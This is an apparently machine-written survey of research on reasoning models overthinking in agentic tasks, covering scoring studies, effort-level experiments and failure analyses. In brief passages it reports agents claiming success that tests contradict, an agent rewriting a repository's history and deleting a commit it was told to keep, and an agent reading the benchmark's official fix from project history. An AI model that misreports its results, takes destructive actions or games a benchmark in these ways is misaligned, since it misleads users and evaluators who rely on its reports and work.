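# The reasoning-action dilemma: overthinking by reasoning models in agentic tasks

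## Why an agent must choose between thinking and acting

At every step of a task, an AI agent can either reason further about what its next action would do or take the action and see what happens. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) named this choice the reasoning-action dilemma after studying how language models repair software. They also described one way of getting the choice wrong, overthinking, in which the agent relies on its own reasoning and fails to seek or use feedback from its environment.

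The dilemma matters most for reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer or act. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, both of which the 2025 study included, are early examples. These models did very well on mathematics and science questions, which usually contain everything needed to answer them. In software repair, however, most of the information the model needs is in the project's files, which it has to open and read.

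### One repair, step by step

A language model by itself takes in text, outputs text and stops. To turn it into an agent, developers surround it with software, called a scaffold, that gives the model tools, runs the actions it requests and returns the results as new text. The agent is the model and the scaffold working in a loop. (Many people call the scaffold a "harness". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) separates the two, but acknowledges that many such terms have no universally accepted definition.) The agent's environment is whatever it acts on and gets results from, such as a code repository, a web site or a game.

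Anthropic has published a typical run of such an agent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues from GitHub. The agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that is not a reasoning model, but reasoning models work in the same loop. The scaffold gave it one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The agent started with a bug report and a copy of the repository from just before its developers fixed the bug. It looked at the repository's layout, then wrote and ran a script that reproduced the bug. Next it edited the source code and ran the script again to check the edit. After 12 steps it submitted its fix, and it passed the project's own tests, which the agent could not see.

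Almost every step in this run depended on the result of an earlier one. The agent had to run its script to learn whether it reproduced the bug, then run it again to learn whether its edit worked. Even a small action, such as an edit, can give the agent new information. The editing tool in this scaffold replaces a piece of text only if that text occurs exactly once in the file, and otherwise returns an error message, so an agent that gets the line slightly wrong finds out immediately.

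A trajectory is the full record of a run. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, represent it as a sequence of triples, each containing a thought, an action and the action's result. The thoughts are sometimes missing. Cuadron and colleagues focused on what agents visibly did because the o1 trajectories they collected did not include the model's reasoning. An agent's statements in the trajectory about its own success can also be wrong. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent reports that a flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

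### The dilemma

*When Should Agents Think?* (2026) gives the choice a compact notation. Let xₜ stand for everything the agent has in front of it before turn t: the task, plus all its earlier reasoning, actions and observations. Let π stand for the model's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it produces each possible output. The agent can act directly:

aₜ ~ π(· | xₜ)

or it can first produce some reasoning rₜ and then choose an action in the light of it:

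rₜ ~ π(· | xₜ), then aₜ ~ π(· | xₜ, rₜ)

Either way, the environment then returns an observation oₜ, which joins the context for the next turn.

The reasoning rₜ draws only on xₜ and what the model learned in training. It can bring out what the context implies, for instance that a bug report points to one function rather than another. But it cannot supply a fact about this repository that is in neither the context nor the model's training. Such a fact can only come from oₜ.

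Cuadron and colleagues describe the same trade-off between direct interaction, in which the model executes actions and receives feedback, and internal reasoning, in which it works through hypothetical outcomes before committing to an action. In their view, a good agent does both rather than acting at every opportunity. When it faces a failing test, it forms hypotheses about the cause but still runs the test soon enough to learn how it actually fails.

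An agent has reason to limit its actions because they take time and their results fill up its context, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once. Anthropic reports that many successful runs took hundreds of turns and more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while other runs continued until the agent had no context left. Bouzenia and Pradel examined 40 runs of OpenHands, the agent framework that Cuadron and colleagues also used, and found an average of 29 rounds and about 1.2 million tokens per run. The totals are this high partly because the model rereads its history on every round, so a long test log adds to the total each time. AutoCodeRover, an agent that locates the bug, writes a patch and stops without testing it, averaged 6 rounds and 23,000 tokens. If an agent could predict what a test would show, it could save a lot of time and tokens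 by not running it.

Acting gives the agent information. In an experiment in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), researchers hid an error message that an agent had already received. In all nine cases, the agent ran another command and got the same error. When the message stayed in view, the agent acted on the error directly. Nine cases of a single error are a small sample, but in them the agent's reasoning did not replace the information it had gotten by acting.

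*CodeScout* (Suri, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from Django, a framework for building websites. An agent that received a sparse bug report explored the repository, tried out fixes and failed after 21 steps. It succeeded in 6 steps when given a report that an earlier pass over the code had enriched with relevant facts. The paper uses this case to show its method at its best, and the gains over the whole benchmark were smaller. With one scaffold, the enriched reports raised the number of issues that GPT-5-mini fixed from 194 to 209. The case is also evidence against any simple rule in favor of acting, since the agent that failed had taken many actions without finding the facts it needed.

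Cuadron and colleagues argue that even an agent with unlimited resources would need feedback from its environment. An agent that neglects feedback remains bound by its "partial or inaccurate world model", its picture of the environment. Suppose the agent wrongly assumes that a certain function is in a certain file. It can go on to plan the edit, the test and the cleanup. Further thought makes the plan more detailed, but every part still rests on the same mistake, which one look at the file would have exposed.

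A calculation with invented numbers shows how errors compound when an agent doesn't check its assumptions. Suppose a repair takes five steps, each of which depends on the one before, and the agent's assumption about each step is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If the agent carries out all five without looking at any result, the chance that everything works is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If it instead checks each step before starting the next, always catches an error, and gets one more try with the same 0.9 chance, each step succeeds with probability 0.99 and all five with probability 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. To do as well without checking, the agent would have to raise its accuracy on every step from 90% to 99% through reasoning alone.

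In real tasks, steps are not independent and checks miss errors. Anthropic found that its agent often concluded it had succeeded when its work later failed the hidden tests.

The argument shows that thinking can help an agent only up to a limit, but not how often agents reach that limit. A model that knows a popular code library well from training may be able to rely on that knowledge, and a little more thought may then be more efficient than running another command. Cuadron and colleagues also worry that reasoning accumulates in the context and can overshadow the real results alongside it. This is plausible, but they base it on observations of trajectories, not on an experiment.

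### Three patterns of overthinking

Cuadron and colleagues found three patterns in the trajectories they read, and they illustrate each with an example in which the environment returns the error "Invalid indentation line 10". They wrote these examples for the language model that rated the trajectories, so none is an excerpt from a real run.

Analysis paralysis means planning at length while making little progress in the environment. In the indentation example, the agent considers rewriting the whole class, and the error comes back. It then says that its approach is not working and that something else needs fixing too, but it never changes line 10, and the error comes back again. Cuadron and colleagues also show an agent asked to add a "skip checks" option to a program. It writes a twenty-step plan, says it is confident that the result will be robust, and ends the task.

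Rogue actions are several dependent actions that the agent issues at once, without waiting for the result of each. After the indentation error, the agent notes that it left something out, calls the editing tool to add it, and calls the tool again in the same turn to change something else. If the first edit fails, the second may depend on code that does not exist. In another example from the study, an agent inserts code and "simultaneously" issues two commands, one to confirm the change and one to run a test script. The problem arises because the actions depend on each other. An agent can safely open three files at once, because it does not need the contents of the first to open the second.

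Premature disengagement means ending the task based on internal reasoning, without checking the result. Here the agent sees the indentation error, says it has the fix, and declares the task finished without applying anything. An agent can also disengage without being overconfident. In the study's other example, the environment reports that a file does not exist, and the agent apologizes, says it cannot solve the problem without outside help, and quits. It could have listed the directory to look for the file elsewhere. Bouzenia and Pradel found a subtler, related pattern when they labeled trajectories by hand. OpenHands sometimes wrote a test to reproduce a bug but never verified that the test could reveal it, which made the final check unreliable.

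The three patterns overlap, so they are perhaps better understood as symptoms of one failure than as separate failures. The agent with the twenty-step plan, for example, shows analysis paralysis and also ends its task without checking anything.

An agent can think for a long time, or fail badly, without overthinking under this definition. In the instructions for their rating model, Cuadron and colleagues give the worst score, 10, to all three indentation examples. They give 0 to an agent that plans in detail and then acts on the plan, and also to one that keeps applying the same failed fix, because it waits for the environment's response each time.

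### The more common meaning of the word

Most research on overthinking concerns reasoning on mathematics and science questions that continues after it has stopped being useful, rather than the choice between thinking and acting. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) controlled how many tokens of reasoning two models produced on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The accuracy of one model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, rose from 28.2% with 500 tokens to 55.8% with 12,000, then fell to 54.9% with 16,000.

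That drop is about half a problem on a set of 60, so it is weak evidence of harm. The leveling-off before it is much clearer. Past about 7,000 tokens of reasoning, the model switched answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. In 54 of the 80 switches to a wrong answer that were examined, the model had explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it.

In such a problem, the model has no environment to consult, so it already has all the information it will get and only has to decide when to stop. Stopping earlier is therefore a natural remedy for overthinking, and it can save a lot of computation on easy questions.

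An agent that overthinks in Cuadron and colleagues' sense has a different problem, and cutting its reasoning short may not help. The agent that declares the indentation error fixed in a few words has hardly reasoned at all, but it gets the worst possible overthinking score because it never looked at line 10 again.

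## What scored records of agent runs show

Cuadron and colleagues studied whether overthinking is associated with failure. They had a language model score thousands of agent runs for overthinking, then compared the scores with how many bugs each agent fixed. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, including OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several of Alibaba's Qwen models. All of them ran in OpenHands with the CodeAct scaffold, in which a single agent handles the whole task and keeps its full history. Today's models are much stronger, so the scores are out of date, but how they relate to each other still matters.

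### The overthinking score

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the judge, read each trajectory and scored it from 0 to 10 using a rubric. A score of 0 to 3 means the agent always interacts with its environment, 4 to 7 means it sometimes relies too much on its own reasoning but still interacts, and 8 to 10 means it relies completely on its reasoning.

Cuadron and colleagues did not tell the judge whether a fix had passed the project's tests, so that the outcome would not influence its ratings. This helped only in part, because the judge could still read every error message the agent had received. They also kept the word "overthinking" out of the instructions, in case the judge applied its own definition, but the template for the judge's answer includes the term "overthinking_score". The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was also one of the models under study, so it rated some runs of its own model.

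To validate the judge, four human experts scored 20 randomly chosen trajectories. The published comparison includes only the average scores of four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-mini, o1 and Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ. The rank correlation between experts and judge is 0.8, which for four items means that the two rankings differ by one swap of neighbors. Two random rankings would agree at least that well one time in six. The experts also gave much higher scores. Their averages lie on a scale from about 3 to 9, and the judge's on one from about 0 to 4. The validation is therefore weak evidence that the judge can rank models, and no evidence that a score of, say, 3 means the same thing from the judge as from an expert. Nevertheless, *ADORA* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, reuses the rubric's questions almost word for word.

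### The correlation with failed repairs

For each model, Cuadron and colleagues plotted the average overthinking score against the resolution rate, which is the share of issues the model fixed. They then fitted a straight line to the reasoning models and another to the rest:

resolution rate = β₀ + β₁ × average overthinking score

The slope β₁ is the difference in resolution rate associated with one extra point of overthinking. For reasoning models it was −7.894, so a model whose average score was one point higher than another's tended to have a resolution rate about 8 percentage points lower. For the other models it was −15.938, or about 16 percentage points lower. Both lines fit closely. R², the share of the variation in resolution rates that a line accounts for, was 0.892 for reasoning models and 0.839 for the others.

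Cuadron and colleagues suspect that the second line is steeper because models without training in reasoning handle long chains of reasoning badly. It could also be steeper because the non-reasoning models' scores varied less than half as much (a spread of 0.751 around their mean, against 1.774 for the reasoning models). A line gets steeper when the same differences in resolution rate go with a narrower range of scores. If the two spreads are standard deviations across the plotted models, resolution rates varied about equally in the two groups, by roughly 13 and 15 percentage points.

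### From correlation to cause

The chart has only 15 points, nine for reasoning models and six for non-reasoning models. Each is the average for one model under one setting, so thousands of trajectories are reduced to 15 observations. The published p-value for the non-reasoning line, 0.010, confirms that the line was fitted to these averages, since six points with an R² of 0.839 give that value. Three of the nine reasoning points are o1 under different settings.

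Because the correlation has only one data point per model, general ability could explain all of it. A more capable model fixes more bugs. It probably also follows the scaffold's instructions better, issues one command at a time and checks its work, all of which give it a low overthinking score. The results on model size fit this explanation. Cuadron and colleagues compared models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters in two families, and smaller models had higher scores in both. The researchers suggest, while calling for further investigation, that small models struggle to make sense of the environment and retreat into their own reasoning after repeated failures, which would mean that the failures lead to the overthinking.

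A better test would compare several runs of one model on the same issue, because neither the model's ability nor the issue's difficulty could explain differences between the runs. The paper's trial of picking the run with the lowest overthinking score out of several comes closest to this.

Some of the correlation comes from the rubric itself, which gives high scores to behavior that also makes a run fail. An agent that gives up because it cannot find a file scores 8 to 10 for premature disengagement and has no fix to submit. Likewise, an agent that plans at length and never edits a file cannot pass the tests. The scores for such runs can predict failure even if the judge does not know the outcome.

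The judge could read the agent's reasoning for most models, but for o1 and o1-mini it saw only the actions and messages. These two models supply four of the nine data points for reasoning models. A low score for o1 could mean that it reasoned briefly, or that it reasoned at great length but the judge couldn't see it.

### Does training to reason raise the score?

Reasoning models averaged 3.505 on the overthinking score, and the other models averaged 2.228. This fits the idea that training a model to reason makes it neglect its environment, but with so few models the gap could be due to chance. If the published spreads are standard deviations across the 15 plotted points, a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The groups also contain models of different sizes from different companies, which could contribute to the gap.

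Comparisons between more similar models give mixed results. QwQ-32B scored 2.28, and Qwen2.5-32B, a non-reasoning model of the same size from the same company, scored 2.31. DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from. Cuadron and colleagues think R1 may have avoided overthinking because it is very large and because DeepSeek gave it little reinforcement learning (training by reward) on software tasks. The distilled R1 models, which are Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's outputs, averaged 6.700, compared with 5.001 for their ordinary counterparts. The gap was narrower among the smaller models, which scored high in both families. Training a model to reason therefore does not always raise its score, and the training method may matter more.

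The most informative comparison of different amounts of reasoning uses a single model, o1, at two reasoning-effort settings, which change how many tokens it spends on reasoning. At high effort, o1 had a slightly lower average overthinking score than at low effort (2.426 versus 2.774) and fixed more issues (29.1% versus 21.0%). These results are strong evidence against reading the paper as a warning about long reasoning. Cuadron and colleagues conclude that more reasoning tokens may reduce overthinking.

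Even that conclusion is tentative, because scores varied far more between runs (by about 3 points either way) than between the two settings. The authors call the difference statistically significant, but with 500 independent runs at each setting it would narrowly miss the usual threshold. Lower overthinking also explains little of the gain in repairs. Based on the slope for reasoning models, a score 0.35 points lower should go with a resolution rate about 2.7 percentage points higher, but the actual difference was 8.1 points. Most of the benefit of high effort probably came from something the score does not measure.

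The paper's text makes both of its main comparisons sound stronger than its tables do. It says that reasoning models scored "nearly three times higher" than the others, but the ratio of the two averages is 1.57. It also says that o1 scored 35% higher at low effort than at high effort, but the averages differ by 14%. The abstract counts 4,018 trajectories and the results section 3,908, and either total is too small for every model to have attempted all 500 issues. The text mentions 19 models, but the appendix lists 17, although counting the three o1 settings separately would make 19. The public record for Cuadron and colleagues lists only the original submission of February 12, 2025, and no revision that would settle these points, so the figures in the tables are safer to use.

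### Acting without using the results

Overthinking includes failing to use feedback as well as failing to seek it, but the rubric mostly measures whether an agent seeks it. Cuadron and colleagues comment that "Stuck in a loop is good" and give an overthinking score of 0 to an agent that keeps applying the same failed fix, even though it learns nothing from the results it waits for.

Evaluators at a group of government AI institutes count the same behavior as a failure. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports their tests of two unnamed open-source models, called Model E and Model F, on cybersecurity puzzles. They flagged every run in which the agent called the same tool with identical arguments for three or more turns in a row, which happened in 28.9% of Model E's runs and 12.4% of Model F's. They also flagged repetitive reasoning, defined as an overlap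 of more than 75% between the wording of one step and the next, and found it in 55.3% of Model E's runs and 3.6% of Model F's.

Model F gave up early more often, which the 2025 rubric would penalize with a score of 8 to 10, while it would penalize Model E's loops less. Model E solved somewhat more puzzles overall, so looping is not obviously worse than quitting, but it was not productive either. On the harder of the two benchmarks, Model E used up its token budget in about 81% of its failed runs, and Seah and colleagues found that doubling the budget hardly helped. Model E also scored much lower on puzzles where it made many redundant calls, although the difficulty of those puzzles could explain both the calls and the low scores.

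Other records of coding agents show a similar pattern. Bouzenia and Pradel found that repeated actions correlate strongly with failure, particularly in the repair agents AutoCodeRover and RepairAgent. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), a study of agents whose tools return errors, classed 48.6% of failed runs as "ineffective continuation", in which the agent keeps calling tools without recovering, and 26.7% as early abandonment. The first figure partly reflects the method, since the researchers used the median number of calls after an error as a cutoff, but too little action still doesn't explain many of these failures.

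*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. It examines 1,184 failed runs and 610 successful ones on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. A language model drafted labels for each run, and two people checked the whole trajectory and settled the labels. For each failed run, they identified the decisive error, the one that led to the failure. Half of the failed runs had made this error by step 7, although the median failed run lasted 27 steps. The most common cause, at 30.7%, was acting on an unverified assumption about the task or the environment.

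This is close to what Cuadron and colleagues worried about, but it does not require long reasoning or a shortage of actions. In one run, GPT-5 used a command to move into a code repository. The command failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It needed one more check at step 2. Instead, it built an entire website in the wrong folder and discovered the mistake at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the repository. An agent like this could get a low overthinking score because it takes one action at a time and waits for each result.

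Zhao and colleagues also compared how agents responded to signs of trouble. Such signs appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but agents acted on at least one of them in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. The method exaggerates this difference because, in a failed run, the researchers counted only responses made before the error became impossible to recover from, which was often within a step or so of the error. In a successful run, the agent had until the end of the run to respond.

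### Comparing runs from a shared state

Picking out the decisive error in a failed run takes hindsight and judgment. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to locate that error by comparing runs. The researchers built ten websites, including a shop and a mail service, and wrote 1,800 tasks for agents to carry out on them. Each site records where the agent is and which facts about each item it has shown the agent, so the researchers can tell when two runs have reached exactly the same state.

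They write a run as a sequence of states and actions:

τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T)

The sites are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. Chung and colleagues find the last state that a successful and a failed run on the same task have in common, then compare what each agent did next. If the failed run went straight to the final action, such as adding an item to the cart, while the successful run did something else first, they call it a premature commit, which is the web version of premature disengagement.

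In one shopping task, an agent had to find a dress with a two-year warranty. UI-TARS, a small model from ByteDance, opened the first likely dress and put it in the cart without scrolling down to check the warranty, but its reasoning stated that the dress had a two-year warranty. On another task, the same model opened all three products on the results page, compared their weights and chose correctly.

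This design isolates a wrong decision much better than a score for the whole run. The other agent succeeded from the shared state, so success was still possible there. Both agents had the same task and had received the same facts from the site, so a harder task or missing information up to that point can't explain why one failed. A premature commit also ends the task, so no later mistake could have caused the failure. An overthinking score, by contrast, combines dozens of decisions into one number, and averaging it by model also mixes in ability. The classification in this design comes from the site's own log and doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

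For premature commits, Chung and colleagues used the successful run to identify what the failed one had skipped. Most often it was opening an item's page or moving on to look at other pages. The skipped step was a search in 10% to 16% of cases among the three smallest models, but in only 1% to 3% among agents built on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest in the study. Those agents too sometimes finished before looking closely at what they had found.

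The comparison also showed the opposite mistake, in which the failed agent continued when the successful one finished. For the GPT-5.4 agent, 64% of these extra actions opened more items.

The two runs in a pair can come from different models, so ability may still affect which agent commits too soon. Chung and colleagues also did not vary how much the agents reasoned, so their results cannot show whether longer reasoning makes agents more or less likely to commit too soon. A quick finish is not always a mistake, either. When asked to find an email that mentioned a certain project, UI-TARS searched for the project's name and marked the right message in three actions. The GPT-5.4 agent searched for the sender instead, read through three threads and took 14 actions to mark the same message.

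## What happens when the same agent is told to think more

The main weakness of comparing different models is that they also differ in general ability. Testing one model on the same tasks and scaffold, and changing only its reasoning effort, avoids this problem. Cuadron and colleagues ran this test only for o1, which fixed more issues at high effort than at low. Other researchers have since run it for more than a dozen newer models.

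The test measures the effect of the effort setting, though, which changes more than the length of the reasoning. At higher effort an agent may also take more actions, check its work more often or stop later. Developers also build the setting in different ways, as *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow effort keywords in their instructions, while Qwen3 models keep to a budget by cutting the reasoning off. Kimi K3's training penalized runs that went over a token budget, and tool-call text counted toward that budget, so lower effort could mean less acting as well as less thinking.

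### 36 comparisons with no clear direction

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (ICLR 2026), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. They tested three Claude models with reasoning off and on high, and OpenAI's o4-mini at low and high effort. More reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark.

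The abstract's claim that higher effort was "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs" overstates the result, because the 21 runs include ties. Even without ties, 21 out of 36 would be weak evidence of harm, since 36 tosses of a fair coin give at least 21 heads about one time in five. The "high" setting was also modest for Anthropic's models, with a budget of 4,096 reasoning tokens. In Zhou and colleagues' mathematics experiment, accuracy was still rising well beyond that budget. The safest reading is that a moderate amount of extra reasoning did not reliably help these agents.

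### Gains and losses behind the total

Sun and colleagues ran a more detailed test on eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They varied the reasoning effort on four benchmarks. Two of them, AIME and the science test GPQA, require only a single answer to each question. The models had to work as agents on the other two, Terminal-Bench, which has 89 tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro, from which they used 44 long software engineering tasks.

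Models often solved more tasks at higher effort. GPT-5.6-luna solved 44 Terminal-Bench tasks at low effort and 63 at xhigh ("extra high"), the highest setting tested for it. But Kimi K3 solved fewer tasks at max (65) than at high (72), and Inkling solved fewer at max (33) than with reasoning off (38).

An agent's total score doesn't show changes in which tasks it solves. When GPT-5.6-sol moved from high to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73. All eight models, including those whose totals rose, failed some Terminal-Bench tasks at their highest setting that they had solved at their lowest.

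It is tempting to conclude that the extra thinking spoiled those eight tasks, but each agent ran each task only once per setting, and an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next without any change of setting. Suppose a task has the same probability p of success at both settings. The chance that the agent solves it in the first run and fails in the second is

p(1 − p)

With p = 0.9, this is 0.09. A benchmark of 89 such tasks would produce about eight losses and eight gains even if effort made no difference. This is only an illustration, since real tasks vary in difficulty.

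Sun and colleagues checked this using published runs from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long coding tasks with four runs per task at each setting. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher setting failed. Even by this measure, Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, lost 12 tasks and gained 7 between high and xhigh. But they acknowledge that such reversals appear "at rates comparable to chance", and they do not present them as evidence that effort lowers the probability of solving a given task. The drop from 76 to 73 therefore doesn't show that xhigh made GPT-5.6-sol worse, only that paying for the highest setting doesn't guarantee a better result on a particular run.

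### More checking and longer runs

Sun and colleagues found that agents checked their work more at higher effort, the opposite of what we would expect if long reasoning made them neglect their environment. They had Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps in a sample of trajectories, and the largest change with effort was in how much agents evaluated their work. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 itself passed at both the lowest and highest effort, the average number of verification labels per run rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On tasks it failed at both, the number rose from 4.3 to 5.5.

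Agents can also check the wrong thing. In one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest setting reported that its answer met a numerical requirement, but the answer failed the benchmark's test for that requirement. The low-effort run passed. In another task, which was to clean up a code repository, GLM-5.2's highest-effort run checked more but also rewrote the repository's history, which removed a commit that the task required it to keep.

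Higher effort also led agents to look for existing answers. The original SWE-Bench Pro leaves the project's full history in the repository, and that history can include the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh, while its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted network access, the model scored 59.1% at both settings. Much of the apparent benefit of thinking more may therefore have come from reading the history, although with only 44 tasks, the comparison could have missed a small real benefit.

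All this activity makes runs longer. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, it averaged 14.7 model calls at low effort and 28.4 at xhigh, and the average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Much of the added cost came from rereading a longer history on every call.

Turning reasoning off can lengthen runs too. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning off, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much. Low-effort reasoning apparently replaced many actions, as one would expect if reasoning can work out what the context already implies. The number of actions therefore doesn't simply rise or fall with effort, so it is hard to attribute a change in results to the reasoning alone.

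### Starting low and retrying

Low effort is enough for many tasks, so an agent could save money by using high effort only when needed, but it is difficult to choose the right level in advance. Sun and colleagues showed models the task description and asked them to pick the lowest effort that would be enough, but the models' choices were not consistently better than random ones.

Their alternative is to start at the lowest reasoning setting and retry from scratch at the highest only if an external check finds that the first attempt failed. If c_L and c_H are the average costs of a low-effort and a high-effort run, and p_L is the probability that the first run succeeds, the expected cost is roughly

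c_L + (1 − p_L) · c_H

This policy is cheaper than always using high effort when c_L is less than p_L · c_H. On Terminal-Bench, it raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% compared with always using xhigh, and cut its cost by 17.4%. Kimi K3's success rate rose from 73.0% to 84.3%, and its cost fell by 30.5%. All eight models solved more tasks, but the policy raised costs for four of them, by as much as 88.3% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

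Sun and colleagues calculated these results from runs they had already recorded. The policy gets credit for every task that either the low-effort or the high-effort run solved, so it can't do worse than the high-effort run alone. It also gets two attempts where the fixed setting gets one. The researchers used the DeepSWE runs for a fairer comparison, in which every policy gets a second attempt after a failure. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task. The lower and upper effort settings are high and max for GLM-5.2, and low and xhigh for the other models.

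| Model | Lower setting twice | Lower, then upper | Upper setting twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8% ($0.03) | 57.1% ($0.31) | 70.6% ($0.43) |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7% ($0.61) | 64.6% ($1.69) | 72.0% ($2.38) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6% ($1.69) | 76.8% ($3.80) | 79.9% ($6.04) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% ($3.81) | 59.0% ($10.99) | 64.2% ($17.61) |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7% ($4.78) | 57.5% ($5.50) | 61.5% ($6.14) |

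With equal numbers of attempts, starting at the lower effort setting saves money but solves fewer tasks than using the upper setting twice. The table is also the study's best evidence that more effort helps agents on long tasks. Two attempts at the upper setting beat two at the lower one for every model, and by a very large margin for GPT-5.6-luna.

The policy depends on a reliable way to check whether an attempt succeeded. Benchmarks have tests for this, but many real users have nothing comparable, and the agent's own judgment is a poor substitute, as GPT-5.6-sol's mistaken report shows. The user must also be able to start again from a clean state, which is easy with a copy of a repository but impossible once an agent has sent an email.

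### Tasks that require exploration

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a pure test of whether agents will learn by acting. It gives agents 28 tools with meaningless names, such as "fn_efc8", and no descriptions, so an agent can find out what a tool does only by calling it. The agent has to complete five tasks in a row, with up to 100 actions for each. In a harder version, seven of the names move to different tools between tasks, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

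Higher effort helped both models tested at several effort settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all five tasks in 55% of episodes at low effort and in 100% at high effort. When the names moved, its completion rate rose from 10% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 85% to 100%, and from 60% to 100% when the names moved.

At low effort, Gemini failed 9 of 20 episodes in the basic version and 18 of 20 in the harder one. In every failure, it quit exploring while it still had actions left. This resembles premature disengagement, a pattern associated with overthinking, but here more reasoning made it rarer.

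More reasoning did not give the agents a better search strategy. When a familiar name produces another tool's output, an agent with a complete record can look up that tool's old name, call it next, and repeat until it finds the missing tool, which takes at most six extra calls. Claude Sonnet 5 took the right next step within three actions in 14.0% of cases at low effort and 14.1% at high, compared with 10.6% for random choice. The abstract says that more reasoning "only amplifies" brute-force search, but the detailed results don't support this for Claude. It searched less wastefully at high effort. When the names moved, its calls to tools it had already explored fell from about 164 per episode at low effort to 132 at high.

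Results were mixed in reverse engineering, where an agent must work out what a compiled program does without its source code. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on security puzzles that hide a secret string in a compiled program. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 51.7% of a subset at low effort, 48.3% at high and 44.8% at extra-high. OpenAI's Codex and GPT-5 dipped at medium effort but did best at the highest setting. At that setting, Codex reached 34.5%, against a baseline of 24.1%, and GPT-5 reached 43.6%, against 36.4%.

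These differences are small in absolute terms. Each agent attempted the 61 benchmark puzzles only once, and Opus's published rates imply that it solved just one or two fewer at each step, so its steady decline could easily be chance. Benkraouda and colleagues also found that agents on these puzzles mostly got stuck on understanding the program's algorithm. Failed runs often repeated commands and analyzed the whole program again, while successful ones moved on to writing code to solve the puzzle. Giving an agent more resources may not get it past this point, since raising Opus's spending limit from $3 to $5 turned only 14% of its failures into successes.

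### When the environment doesn't wait

Unlike a code repository, a video game keeps changing while a model thinks. *LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) tested agents on 36 tasks in the battle game League of Legends, such as buying a certain item or destroying a turret within a time limit. The game continues while the agent receives a screenshot, reasons and sends mouse and keyboard actions. Two experienced human players showed that all 36 tasks were possible.

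GPT-6 Astra completed 9 tasks at low effort, 9 at medium and 6 at high. From low to high effort, its average response time rose from 7.5 to 16.7 seconds and its average number of turns fell from 43.9 to 27.1. It ran out of time on 23 tasks at high effort. Two other models also completed fewer tasks at high effort than at low. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 5 at low, 4 at medium and 4 at high, and DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash completed 2, 1 and 0.

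In one run, Astra, at medium effort, saw its character fighting monsters and took 145 seconds to respond. During the delay, the character killed a monster and then died. Astra then clicked where the fight had been, and in the next screenshot an inactivity warning covered that spot.

This problem comes from thinking, but it isn't overthinking as Cuadron and colleagues define it, because the agent did base its action on the screenshot. The screenshot was out of date by the time the agent acted. A faster model or a slower game would reduce the problem without making the agent more likely to use feedback.

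Yu notes that the results do not isolate the effect of delay. Sol took longer to respond at medium effort than at high, so more effort doesn't consistently mean more delay. A difference of three tasks is also small with one run per task. Pausing the game while the model reasons could separate delay from other effects of effort. Fast responses aren't enough to solve the tasks. DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash responded in about 3 seconds at low effort but solved far fewer tasks than Astra, and in one recorded game it repeatedly clicked in the wrong places.

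### Reasoning in place of a tool

None of these effort experiments shows an agent neglecting its environment because it thought more. Żywot, Chen and colleagues describe such cases in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026). Their system uses the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model. One copy, the orchestrator, plans the work and delegates it to helpers that search the web, run code and read files. The researchers could turn thinking on or off separately for the orchestrator and the helpers.

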